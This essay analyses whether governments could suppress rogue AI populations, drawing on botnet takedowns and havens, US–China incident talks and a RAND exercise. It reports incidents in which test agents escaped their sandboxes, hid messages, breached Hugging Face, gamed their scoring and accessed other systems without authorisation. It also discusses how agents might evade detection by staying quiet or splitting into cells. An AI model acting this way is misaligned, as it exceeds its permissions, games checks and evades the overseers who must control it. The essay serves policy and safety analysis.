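A country willing to be strict could probably remove most of its leftover infections by giving them higher priority. Çetin and colleagues found that over 87 percent of the addresses infected with Mirai were in consumer broadband networks, where a provider can identify the customer and restrict the connection. The government would need to require providers to do this, and would need to give them much better data on infections. It would also need the power to keep a device offline until its owner replaced it, and to hold shops and online marketplaces responsible for selling infected devices. Deleting malware remotely under a court order could help where owners did nothing, but it would not repair a device sold with malware in its firmware.

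A government with these powers could make owners unplug even devices that can't be updated. Governments don't do this today because they don't want to force people to stop using things they have paid for. Since priority includes tolerance of collateral damage, this is mostly a limit that higher priority could remove. The government could also compensate owners, which would make the policy less unfair and probably less unpopular.

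Providers could also use a milder quarantine that blocks only malicious traffic. If a botnet relies on a few known command servers, this could make infected devices harmless with little disruption for their owners. It would be much less useful against BadBox 3.0, whose operators rent out the devices so that criminals' traffic looks like an ordinary household's.

Some infections would remain even then. About 8 percent of the quarantined customers in the study were still infected after two weeks, and providers can't quarantine devices that their sensors don't detect. Conficker also infected many computers in companies, universities and government offices, which consumer providers don't control.

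But the largest share of the remaining infections would be in other countries. The researchers saw Mirai infections in 232 countries and territories, while a quarantine law binds providers in only one. Suppose countries with half of the world's infected devices adopted strict quarantine and cut their infections to 8 percent of the original number, while the other countries did nothing. The world would still have 54 percent of its original infections, and it would have 50 percent even if the strict countries cleaned every device.

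## Countries and hosting companies that shelter operators

A haven can shelter a botnet's operators, its command servers or the infected devices. Sheltered operators can build a new botnet after a takedown, while sheltered command servers keep the existing one running. Rogue AI has no operators, so only a haven for machines would help it. Most of the famous botnet cases involve havens for operators, which limits how well their history applies to AI.

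### How operators stay free

If prosecutors in Pittsburgh charge a man in southern Russia with running a botnet, they can't arrest him there, so they need Russia to hand him over or put him on trial. Russia's constitution forbids it to hand over its own citizens, and the two countries have no extradition treaty, as Jobs & Hire's *Evgeniy Bogachev* (2015) notes. Russian police could investigate him, but they would be spending their time on crimes against Americans. Many operators avoid Russian victims by writing malware that checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian.

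Officials may ignore botnet operators, take bribes from them or use their skills. Healey and Knake distinguish between governments that use botnets against other countries, governments that harbour the criminals who run them, and governments that can't police their own territory. They propose sanctions, limits on investment and public shaming for the first two groups, and practical help for the third.

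US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev as an administrator of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The Justice Department's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* linked the botnet to more than 1 million infections and over $100 million in losses, and offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. No other reward on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals exceeded $1 million, according to CIO's *DOJ offers $3 million reward for Gameover Zeus botnet suspect*. An FBI official said Russia's security service was willing to work with the United States on cybercrime, but Jobs & Hire reported that this was unrelated to Bogachev's case.

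IBTimes UK's *World's most wanted hacker Evgeniy Bogachev fuelled Kremlin's espionage efforts* later described Bogachev as living openly in Russia, reportedly with luxury cars and a yacht. US authorities believed his work had helped Russian espionage, which would have given Russian officials a reason to protect him. More than eleven years after the reward offer, there is still no public sign of his arrest.

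In 2014, police and security companies cut the operators off from his botnet, GameOver Zeus, in Operation Tovar, which Krebs on Security covered at the time. Criminals soon tried to build a replacement, but the original network never recovered. So a haven for operators doesn't guarantee that a particular botnet survives, but somebody with the skill, money and contacts to build another one remains free.

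Emotet's operators did rebuild after a police takedown. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. That April, an update from a police server deleted Emotet from infected computers. Police have rarely dealt with both the servers and the infected computers so thoroughly. By November Emotet was back, at first on a smaller scale, because TrickBot's operators had installed it on computers they already controlled. In the earlier model's terms, police had removed most of the population but had not stopped the inflow.

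It is less clear that any government sheltered Emotet's operators. Ukrainian police arrested two suspects during the takedown, but in 2024 European police were still asking the public to help identify the leader. His anonymity may have protected him as well as living in a country that refused to arrest him would have.

### Bulletproof hosting

A bulletproof host is a company that rents servers to criminals whom other hosting companies would reject. According to Healey and Knake, these companies claim that they can't afford to check what their customers do or respond to every complaint. An honest but badly run company would make the same claim. Bulletproof hosts also attract lawful businesses with their low prices.

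A hosting company's lawful customers can protect its criminal ones, whether or not the company intends this. Suppose a host has 2,000 customers, and 200 of them run command servers or sell stolen data. If internet providers elsewhere block all the host's addresses, they also cut off 1,800 customers who may have done nothing wrong. If they block only the addresses used by the 200, the host can give those customers new ones the same afternoon.

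Internet providers have occasionally cut off an entire hosting company. In November 2008, two large providers disconnected McColo, a California company that hosted several spam botnets, including Srizbi. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately and took months to recover. McColo was in a country with capable police, so it had survived through inattention rather than government protection.

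Healey and Knake think internet providers could block hosting companies more often if respectable hosts first removed criminals from their own servers. The criminals would then have to gather at hosts that knowingly accept them, and a block would affect fewer innocent customers. Providers can also block a botnet's commands on their own networks without blocking the host, as AT&T and CenturyLink were testing in 2018. This doesn't require shutting down a command server abroad, but other providers would have to do the same for their own customers.

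In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware gang. Dutch police also seized 127 of its servers, which they could reach only because the company had put them in Amsterdam. In July, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a host in St Petersburg. In November, it sanctioned a British company, accusing Aeza of using it to evade the July sanctions. Sanctions can't close a company that its own government tolerates, but they make it harder for the company to do business abroad.

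Before the US sanctioned Aeza, Russian police had arrested its director in a case about an online drug market that served Russians. The hosting company apparently had little to fear from the police while its customers harmed only foreigners.

### Why some operators lost their protection

Russia's arrest of members of REvil, a ransomware gang, looks like part of a bargain. In 2021, REvil extorted the meat company JBS and attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, and President Biden pressed President Putin to act against such gangs. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided the homes of 14 suspected members at the request of the United States. At the time, Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and negotiating with Washington. It gave up very little by making the arrests, because a foreign operation had already knocked REvil's servers offline. The larger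 Conti gang kept operating.

Cooperation on the case ended after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the suspects, mostly of offences involving payment cards. Four of them were released in 2025 because of the time they had already spent in custody. The case shows that Russia could act quickly against cybercriminals when it wanted to, and that a government can withdraw this kind of cooperation as soon as its other interests change.

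Police arrested the alleged operator of the 911 S5 botnet without any haven changing its policy. US prosecutors accuse YunHe Wang, a Chinese citizen, of hiding malware in free VPN programs to build the botnet, which included more than 19 million internet addresses. He allegedly made about $99 million renting the connections to criminals. China does not extradite its own citizens, but Wang owned property in several other countries, and Singapore's police arrested him in May 2024 at the request of the United States.

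An operator who leaves his haven to enjoy his money abroad risks arrest, and the haven no longer protects him once police catch him. Nothing similar would weaken an AI population in a haven, because the copies there would keep running even if police deleted a copy abroad.

### Whether a government would shelter rogue AI

The hopeful argument holds only if nearly every government would treat rogue AI differently from botnets. There is a reasonable case that they would, although it is a reconstruction and not any one author's. A criminal operator can pay officials, spare local victims and carry out attacks that the government can deny. Officials have much less reason to trust an AI population that nobody controls. Its copies might rob local banks or break into local ministries, and there would be nobody to threaten if they did. The host government would then have the same reason to act that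 Russia had against the drug market.

Self-interest will lead a country to remove the rogue AI copies running there only if they do a lot of harm at home. Suppose removing them would cost $500 million, and they do $100 million of damage in that country and $5 billion elsewhere. The country would lose less by leaving them alone. If copies keep arriving from abroad, removal would prevent even less of the damage at home.

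A government would also have to believe the warning, which would probably come from a foreign company or intelligence agency. American-made agents breaking into Chinese computers would look very much like an American attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that such an incident wasn't deliberate. Any assurance would have to overcome existing suspicion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

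Another government might believe the warning and want the AI for itself. If a leading company's best model escaped, a rival government could obtain a full copy of weights that were very expensive to develop. It could isolate one copy for study and delete the rest, which would still help with removal. But it might let some copies run to see what they could do, or in the hope of using them as Russia allegedly used Bogachev. A small open-weight model would be much less tempting, since anyone can download one.

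Many governments would lack the means to remove rogue AI. Russia could have arrested Bogachev with a handful of police officers, but clearing AI copies from a million TV boxes would take the kind of compulsory cleanup that even rich countries haven't managed for botnets. A country with 30 people in its cybersecurity agency could be a haven even if its leaders wanted the copies gone. This is the easiest case to improve, because other countries could send money, equipment and staff.

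One lax country may be enough to keep a population going. Hjalmar Wijk argues that if the United States and its allies confiscated powerful graphics cards, some other country could keep looser rules. In the earlier haven calculation, copies also kept spreading from the haven however hard everyone else worked to stop them. But the number of suitable machines would limit how many copies a haven could hold. A poor country with no large data centres couldn't shelter many copies of a frontier model, but it might have plenty of TV boxes for a botnet to infect.

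An AI agent with money might not need a friendly government. A bulletproof host that asks its customers no questions wouldn't find out that one of them was an AI. If the host's owner did know, he might object because the agent could attack him too, or he might equally keep it as a customer because it paid on time.

Other governments could act without the haven's consent. Healey and Knake think that if a country fails to set up ways to receive and act on complaints, a foreign government could authorise the takedown of a command server there. They would keep this as a last resort, because the country might see even a limited action as hostile. Deleting AI copies from 100,000 privately owned devices would be far more intrusive than taking down one server. A frightened government might still do it in a small country, but it would probably have to ask a nuclear-armed country for permission.

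### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss how they might handle such a case. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In 2018, Healey and Knake suggested that a campaign for zero botnets could begin with something as simple as a handshake between the two countries' presidents.

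A channel for reporting incidents is much weaker than an agreement to remove anything. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which ones to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them.

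Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, they might say nothing about a rogue AI population in its first weeks, when it was spreading quietly and would be easiest to eliminate. Triolo's trigger would catch it earlier but produce many more notices, most of them about agents that stopped by themselves or that someone had already stopped.

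Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, observers were still asking what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the line, as The Straits Times reported. At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported agreement concerns weapons that armies control, so even if both countries keep to it, it would not cover agents that nobody controls.

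The AI talks are also tied to a trade dispute. According to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations in New York. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through the same negotiations. No outcome from that round appears to be public yet. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see these restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

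Beijing suspended an earlier hotline between the two countries in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could similarly stop being used because of a dispute unrelated to AI. Triolo, however, thinks it could remain useful in tense periods, provided both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

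There are some signs that shared interests can lead to practical cooperation between China and the United States. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries' work against telecommunications and online fraud had already produced positive results. That is his own assessment, but fraud is a fair comparison because it has victims in both countries and often crosses borders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful about AI. He told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, partly because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

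Suppose an American company found copies of a rogue agent on 40,000 routers in Guangdong. A useful notice to China would have to include the routers' addresses and a way to recognise the agent, which would reveal how much the Americans could see inside Chinese networks. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the list was complete and whether the agent was really an American spying tool. If they believed the notice, they would still have to get the routers cleaned, and the two governments have announced nothing that obliges them to try.

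## Whether a rogue AI population would be recognised and given priority

Before a government can give a rogue AI population high priority, somebody has to notice the activity, find out that an AI without an operator is behind it, and judge it dangerous. Officials then have to agree on who should act. Botnet investigators can usually assume that a person is responsible, even if they never identify them. Investigators of rogue AI would have to show that nobody is operating it, which is difficult because the activity would look much the same if an operator were hiding well.

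### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a crisis exercise run by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND held four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president, and had to recommend a response.

In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

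In the first half, participants' proposals depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with the same emergency. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. But participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

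Giving the threat high priority could therefore do harm if this happened before anyone had identified it as rogue AI. A frightened government might direct enormous resources against China while the AI agents kept spreading, and lose the cooperation it needed to remove them.

The exercise is weak evidence of what real officials would choose. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one session included only one. The options would still conflict, whoever was playing.

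A more serious limitation is that the designers supplied the facts that would be hardest to get. The scenario included twenty-six deaths, so participants didn't have to notice the activity or decide whether it was dangerous. After a week, the designers told them that no human was in control. Participants recognised this gap and wanted a way to find out quickly where an AI agent came from, who owned it and whether an attack was an accident. They also noted that most of the experts work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

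### Identifying the Hugging Face attackers

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how identification worked in a real case. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack, and had turned off some of their safeguards. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers outside the test. They broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, using previously unknown flaws and login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet.

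Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its monitoring software used language models to pick out suspicious events, and AI tools then helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, but Hugging Face didn't know this and suggested that they used either a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

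OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July then led its staff to suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and it had seen the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

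Identifying the agents took nine days from the start of the break-in and required two companies to compare their evidence. If the agents had been running on strangers' devices, no second company would have had matching records, and Hugging Face could reasonably have gone on believing that a criminal was directing them.

The delay was also longer than nine days, because OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were getting out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

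- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The board was in Artifactory, a service meant for installing software.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and probing OpenAI's network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
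- On 5 July, after the agents had sent so much traffic that Artifactory crashed, staff found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, blocked the flaw they had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents created a new message board and got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed a security flaw, which was a sensible response to what they thought had happened. Different people had noticed different parts of the problem, but about eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the link to Hugging Face. A rogue AI population that doubled every three days would have grown more than 100,000-fold in that time, if it had enough machines.

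An AI that was trying to avoid people might take longer to find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what these agents were doing, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. AND Magazine's *Part 2* notes that the agents were trying to deceive this software, not people.

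But companies can shorten these delays. OpenAI believes that the monitoring in its products, which wasn't active in the test, would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, but the monitoring works only on models that OpenAI runs itself.

### Other delays in 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes the site the agent accessed as a portal for Medicare statistics, so the agent may not have seen anyone's medical records. In May, a Gemini model got onto the internet during a test because the test environment was badly configured. It entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed ones, which Google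 confirmed in September.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The task was to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, from a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* recounts that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, and the agents sent more than 36,000 requests to a decoy Epoch had prepared. Epoch still couldn't independently confirm which model the agents used and had to rely on Trajectory Labs, which named Gemini 4 Argon.

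| Target | When agents acted | When the developer linked the activity to its agents | When the link became known outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare files | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Three companies entered by Gemini | May | – | Confirmed in September |
| Epoch AI | From 20 October | – | By 16 November |

The last column mixes private notices with public reports, so the delays aren't strictly comparable. The table also omits undiscovered incidents, which probably makes recognition look faster than it is. Still, Hugging Face and Epoch quickly noticed that something was wrong, but finding out whose agents were responsible took longer or required the responsible organisation to come forward.

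These agents ran on infrastructure that their developers could switch off, so the incidents provide evidence about recognition but little evidence about removal. Even with full control of its computers, OpenAI did not find everything at once. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running and receiving little traffic. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it breaks into, so nobody would have this kind of control over it if someone released it.

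### What governments and companies did next

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights, stopped training and running the model on 25 July, and delayed other large training runs. It also let METR's team investigate, with three people working at its offices for a total of six days. That is a small investigation for what OpenAI considers the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation.

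US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

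Prosecutors have announced no charges over the attack. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out.

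Independent investigation also remains optional. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with outside researchers. One commenter on METR's investigation objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI had set for it. He wanted the law to give investigators of serious incidents the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

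This is weak evidence that autonomy alone doesn't alarm governments, because the attack did little damage and was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew what it was. The intruders opened only five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to the hacking tests. By the time officials could have treated the attack as an emergency, a well-known American company was shutting the agents down. Officials might react very differently to agents that kept spreading after they were discovered.

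Schneier suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". If he is right, officials respond at least as much to who is responsible as to what the agents did. A rogue population would have no foreign government to blame and no American company to take charge. Somebody would have to decide whether the police, the military or the owners of the infected machines should deal with it, and nobody had to make that decision in the 2026 incidents.

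### Would autonomy alone alarm governments?

Rogue AI agents would probably alarm officials, who would have no operator to threaten or arrest and couldn't be sure what the agents would do next month. In all four RAND sessions, participants wanted to attack the agents once they learned that no one controlled them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator of the attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

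Some officials are already quick to suspect AI. In November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. He also said he was 98 percent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Such suspicion might help officials recognise a rogue AI sooner, but repeated false alarms could make them slower to believe a real one.

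The outages got political attention because they disrupted people's lives. AND Magazine reports that all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded to know what had caused the halt to flights, which had nothing to do with AI. A population of agents running quietly on TV boxes would not cause that kind of disruption, so it would probably get less political attention.

*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, started a debate about AI agents that spread by themselves. Some participants hoped that such agents would frighten people into preparing for more dangerous AI. One commenter replied that they might instead become a background nuisance that gradually accustoms people to low-level harm. He thought the Hugging Face attack was a nearly ideal warning because it was dramatic and did little damage, whereas self-spreading agents could easily cause mounting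 damage without any single dramatic event.

The history of botnets supports the commenter. The KV botnet alarmed the FBI's director with only a few hundred routers, and TrickBot drew the US military's attention shortly before an election, but private companies did much of the work against the far larger BadBox 2.0. Governments seem to prioritise botnets much more for what someone might do with them than for their size or how hard they are to remove.

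People may also get used to AI agents breaking rules. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. In July, according to Tribune Online, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Each incident is minor, so it would be strange for a government to treat each one as an emergency.

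Criminals' use of AI also makes rogue agents harder to recognise. On 13 November, the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, a free AI-driven tool, to automate break-ins from the first scan to the theft of data. As more criminals use such tools, an investigator who finds an AI agent breaking into computers will have more reason to assume that somebody sent it. The case would then join a long backlog of ordinary cybercrime cases.

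Even an agreed definition wouldn't guarantee priority. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Copies of a rogue AI running on a few thousand TV boxes could meet this definition while doing almost no harm. Officials could acknowledge that they had lost control and still decide to deal with more urgent problems first.

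The essay *personality self replicators* proposes a better basis for the decision: how hard it is to prevent a replicator from spreading, how hard it would be to shut down, and how much harm it would do. For an ordinary nuisance, a government can sensibly wait until the harm justifies the expense. But a self-copying population has probably done the least harm while it is still small and easy to remove, so a government that waited for serious damage would act when removal was hardest.

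I expect the response to depend heavily on the kind of AI. If one of the most capable models escaped, its developer would have strong reasons to look for it, and officials would worry about what it could do. Copies of a small open-weight model on cheap devices would cause much less alarm, but those are the copies that nobody could switch off centrally.

### What staying quiet would cost the agents

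An AI agent could stay below the threshold for a government response without understanding politics. If defenders mostly remove agents that crash machines or steal large sums, the remaining agents will tend to be those that attract less attention. An agent that planned ahead could also hold back deliberately, though in either case restraint would slow it down.

Suppose an agent using all of a TV box's processor needs 10 hours of computation to break into another box. The owner may notice that films keep freezing and unplug the box. If the agent uses only 5 percent of the processor, the owner probably won't notice, but the same work takes 200 hours, or more than eight days.

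If only computing power limited growth, a population that could double every 3 days at full speed would double every 60 days at 5 percent of that speed. Growing from 1,000 copies to a million would take about 20 months instead of one. Over that period, manufacturers would patch some flaws and owners would replace some devices, even if nobody knew that the agents existed.

A rogue AI population that doubles every 60 days grows by about 1.2 percent a day, so defenders might eliminate it without a special effort if they ordinarily remove agents faster than that. Owners removed Mirai infections at roughly 10 percent a day, which would be fast enough, but they removed Conficker, which survived restarts, at only 0.13 percent a day. For quiet agents, the ability to survive a restart might matter more than whether any government had noticed them.

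Quiet populations may also find it hard to stay quiet. Each copy gains by using more computing power, but all of them share the risk of discovery. In OpenAI's tests, for example, the agents' combined traffic crashed the service they were using to communicate, which led staff to investigate. Later, one agent complained on the message board that others had ignored requests to pause. If copies differ in how fast they spread, the faster ones will also become more common until defenders notice and start removing them.

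Some designs would cause owners little disruption. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* describes text that spreads by tricking ordinary AI agents into following and passing on its instructions. It would run on computing power that owners expected their agents to use, so there would be no unexplained slowdown. An owner would have to review the agent's reasoning or actions to discover that anything was wrong.

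Restraint could also be temporary. Agents that had spread slowly for two years could start using all of their devices' processors on the same day. A government that had considered them a nuisance would then have to remove a million copies instead of a thousand.

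## Whether a determined effort would work against AI agents

If governments recognised a rogue AI population, agreed that nobody controlled it and made removing it a very high priority, they could almost certainly make it smaller. People who have debated this since 2024 disagree less than they seem to, because some are asking whether defenders could keep the agents few and weak, and others whether defenders could remove every one.

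### The 2024 debate

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher in Paris, argued online that an AI able to replicate and adapt would be extremely hard to get rid of. If renting a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, costs $1 an hour, an agent that steadily earns more than that can pay for itself and save up for a second copy, which can then do the same. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but he thought the AI could persist like an endemic virus. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies wouldn't eliminate it, because copies could lie dormant on home computers, and anyone who had saved the model could start it again. But he thought people could probably stop early versions that adapted badly, if these caused enough disruption for anyone to try.

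Richard Ngo thought this threat was overrated for any AI short of superintelligence. He argued that agents at the fringes of society would constantly have to evade people trying to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. Growth would make them easier to catch, since agents that spent millions of dollars on computing would amount to a large criminal organisation, which police have many ways to detect. Ngo conceded that it would be hard to stop agents from earning money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power.

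Another participant said they had rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end AI chips, without any identity check. So at least some companies were not screening customers in 2024. We can infer little from this about whether governments could make companies screen customers, because governments had hardly tried.

Hjalmar Wijk made the best case that agents could survive, arguing that in a world like today's, even a concerted effort might fail to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability. Large numbers of powerful graphics processors are in private hands, and nobody tracks them. The agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so finding one would not lead defenders to the rest. Wijk compared the agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived enormous efforts to eliminate them.

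One weakness of this comparison is that insurgents usually have sympathisers who feed and hide them, while AI agents might have few. But some people would probably help them for money without asking questions, as bulletproof hosts already do for botnet operators.

### Limiting and eliminating

Wijk said it was certainly possible to limit the scale of rogue AI operations. He thought the world could deny the agents access to most of the supply of graphics processors, and that the agents' position would worsen as companies handled newer chips more carefully. He did not claim that the agents could get even 5 percent of all graphics processors, or that survival alone would let them take over or do significant damage.

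Ngo didn't claim that defenders would find every copy. He mainly argued that the agents would stay small and fall further behind, so he and Wijk can both be right. If defenders reduced a population from 50,000 graphics processors to 500 and then got stuck, Ngo could say that the agents no longer mattered much, and Wijk that they were still there.

Eliminating a population of AI agents can be much harder than suppressing it. Suppose the population consists of 200 independent cells, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one within a year. On average they will find 190, which is an excellent result for suppression, but the chance that they find all 200 is only about 1 in 30,000. To have a better than 80 percent chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. Meanwhile, the surviving cells could set up new ones.

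These odds assume that the cells are independent, and Wijk's argument depends on the agents making them so. This may be difficult for copies of one model, because they tend to make similar mistakes. If all 200 cells chose hosting companies in the same way, one discovery could expose most of them.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a small remnant would matter. Ngo compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far more destructive. North Korea's programme would be a real problem, but it would fall further behind, and if the United States and China had the will to stop racing, they could deal with North Korea too. Similarly, he thought a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue agents.

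Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was less sure. If AI companies slowed down because their models had become dangerous, agents outside anyone's control would not have to, and might catch up. He guessed that quite powerful AIs in the wild could make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work. He put the chance that Ngo was right overall at about 60 percent, which he didn't find reassuring enough. He also suspected that a complete defence might require measures too extreme for organisations to accept, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents that might themselves break the law.

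Falling behind would also reduce a rogue AI's power more than its chances of survival. Conficker was out of date within a few years but was still on nearly a million computers. A rogue AI has to keep up with the leading companies to compete with them, but to survive it only has to stay ahead of the defences on the worst-protected machines it can use.

### Valuable hardware and neglected machines

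In August 2026, the LessWrong post *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* restarted the argument. A reply the next day defended a view close to Ngo's with a new point about hardware. Computers that can run the most advanced models are extremely valuable, so their owners have good reason to watch them. If agents openly took over a data centre, the owner would switch it off, reset everything and restart it. Agents that took only 1 percent of its capacity might escape notice, but they would have far less computing power than the defenders.

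The reply also argued that an escaped model would enter a world already full of similar models, many of them working on computer security, and that defenders would have better models and more chips to run them on. Its author forecast that rogue agents would never control more than about 1 percent of the world's computing power for running AI models.

This is a forecast of suppression, but it could still leave the agents with a lot of hardware. If the world had 10 million chips running AI models, 1 percent would be 100,000 chips. The forecast is only an upper limit, and the author may have expected much less. It is also compatible with what Wijk said two years earlier.

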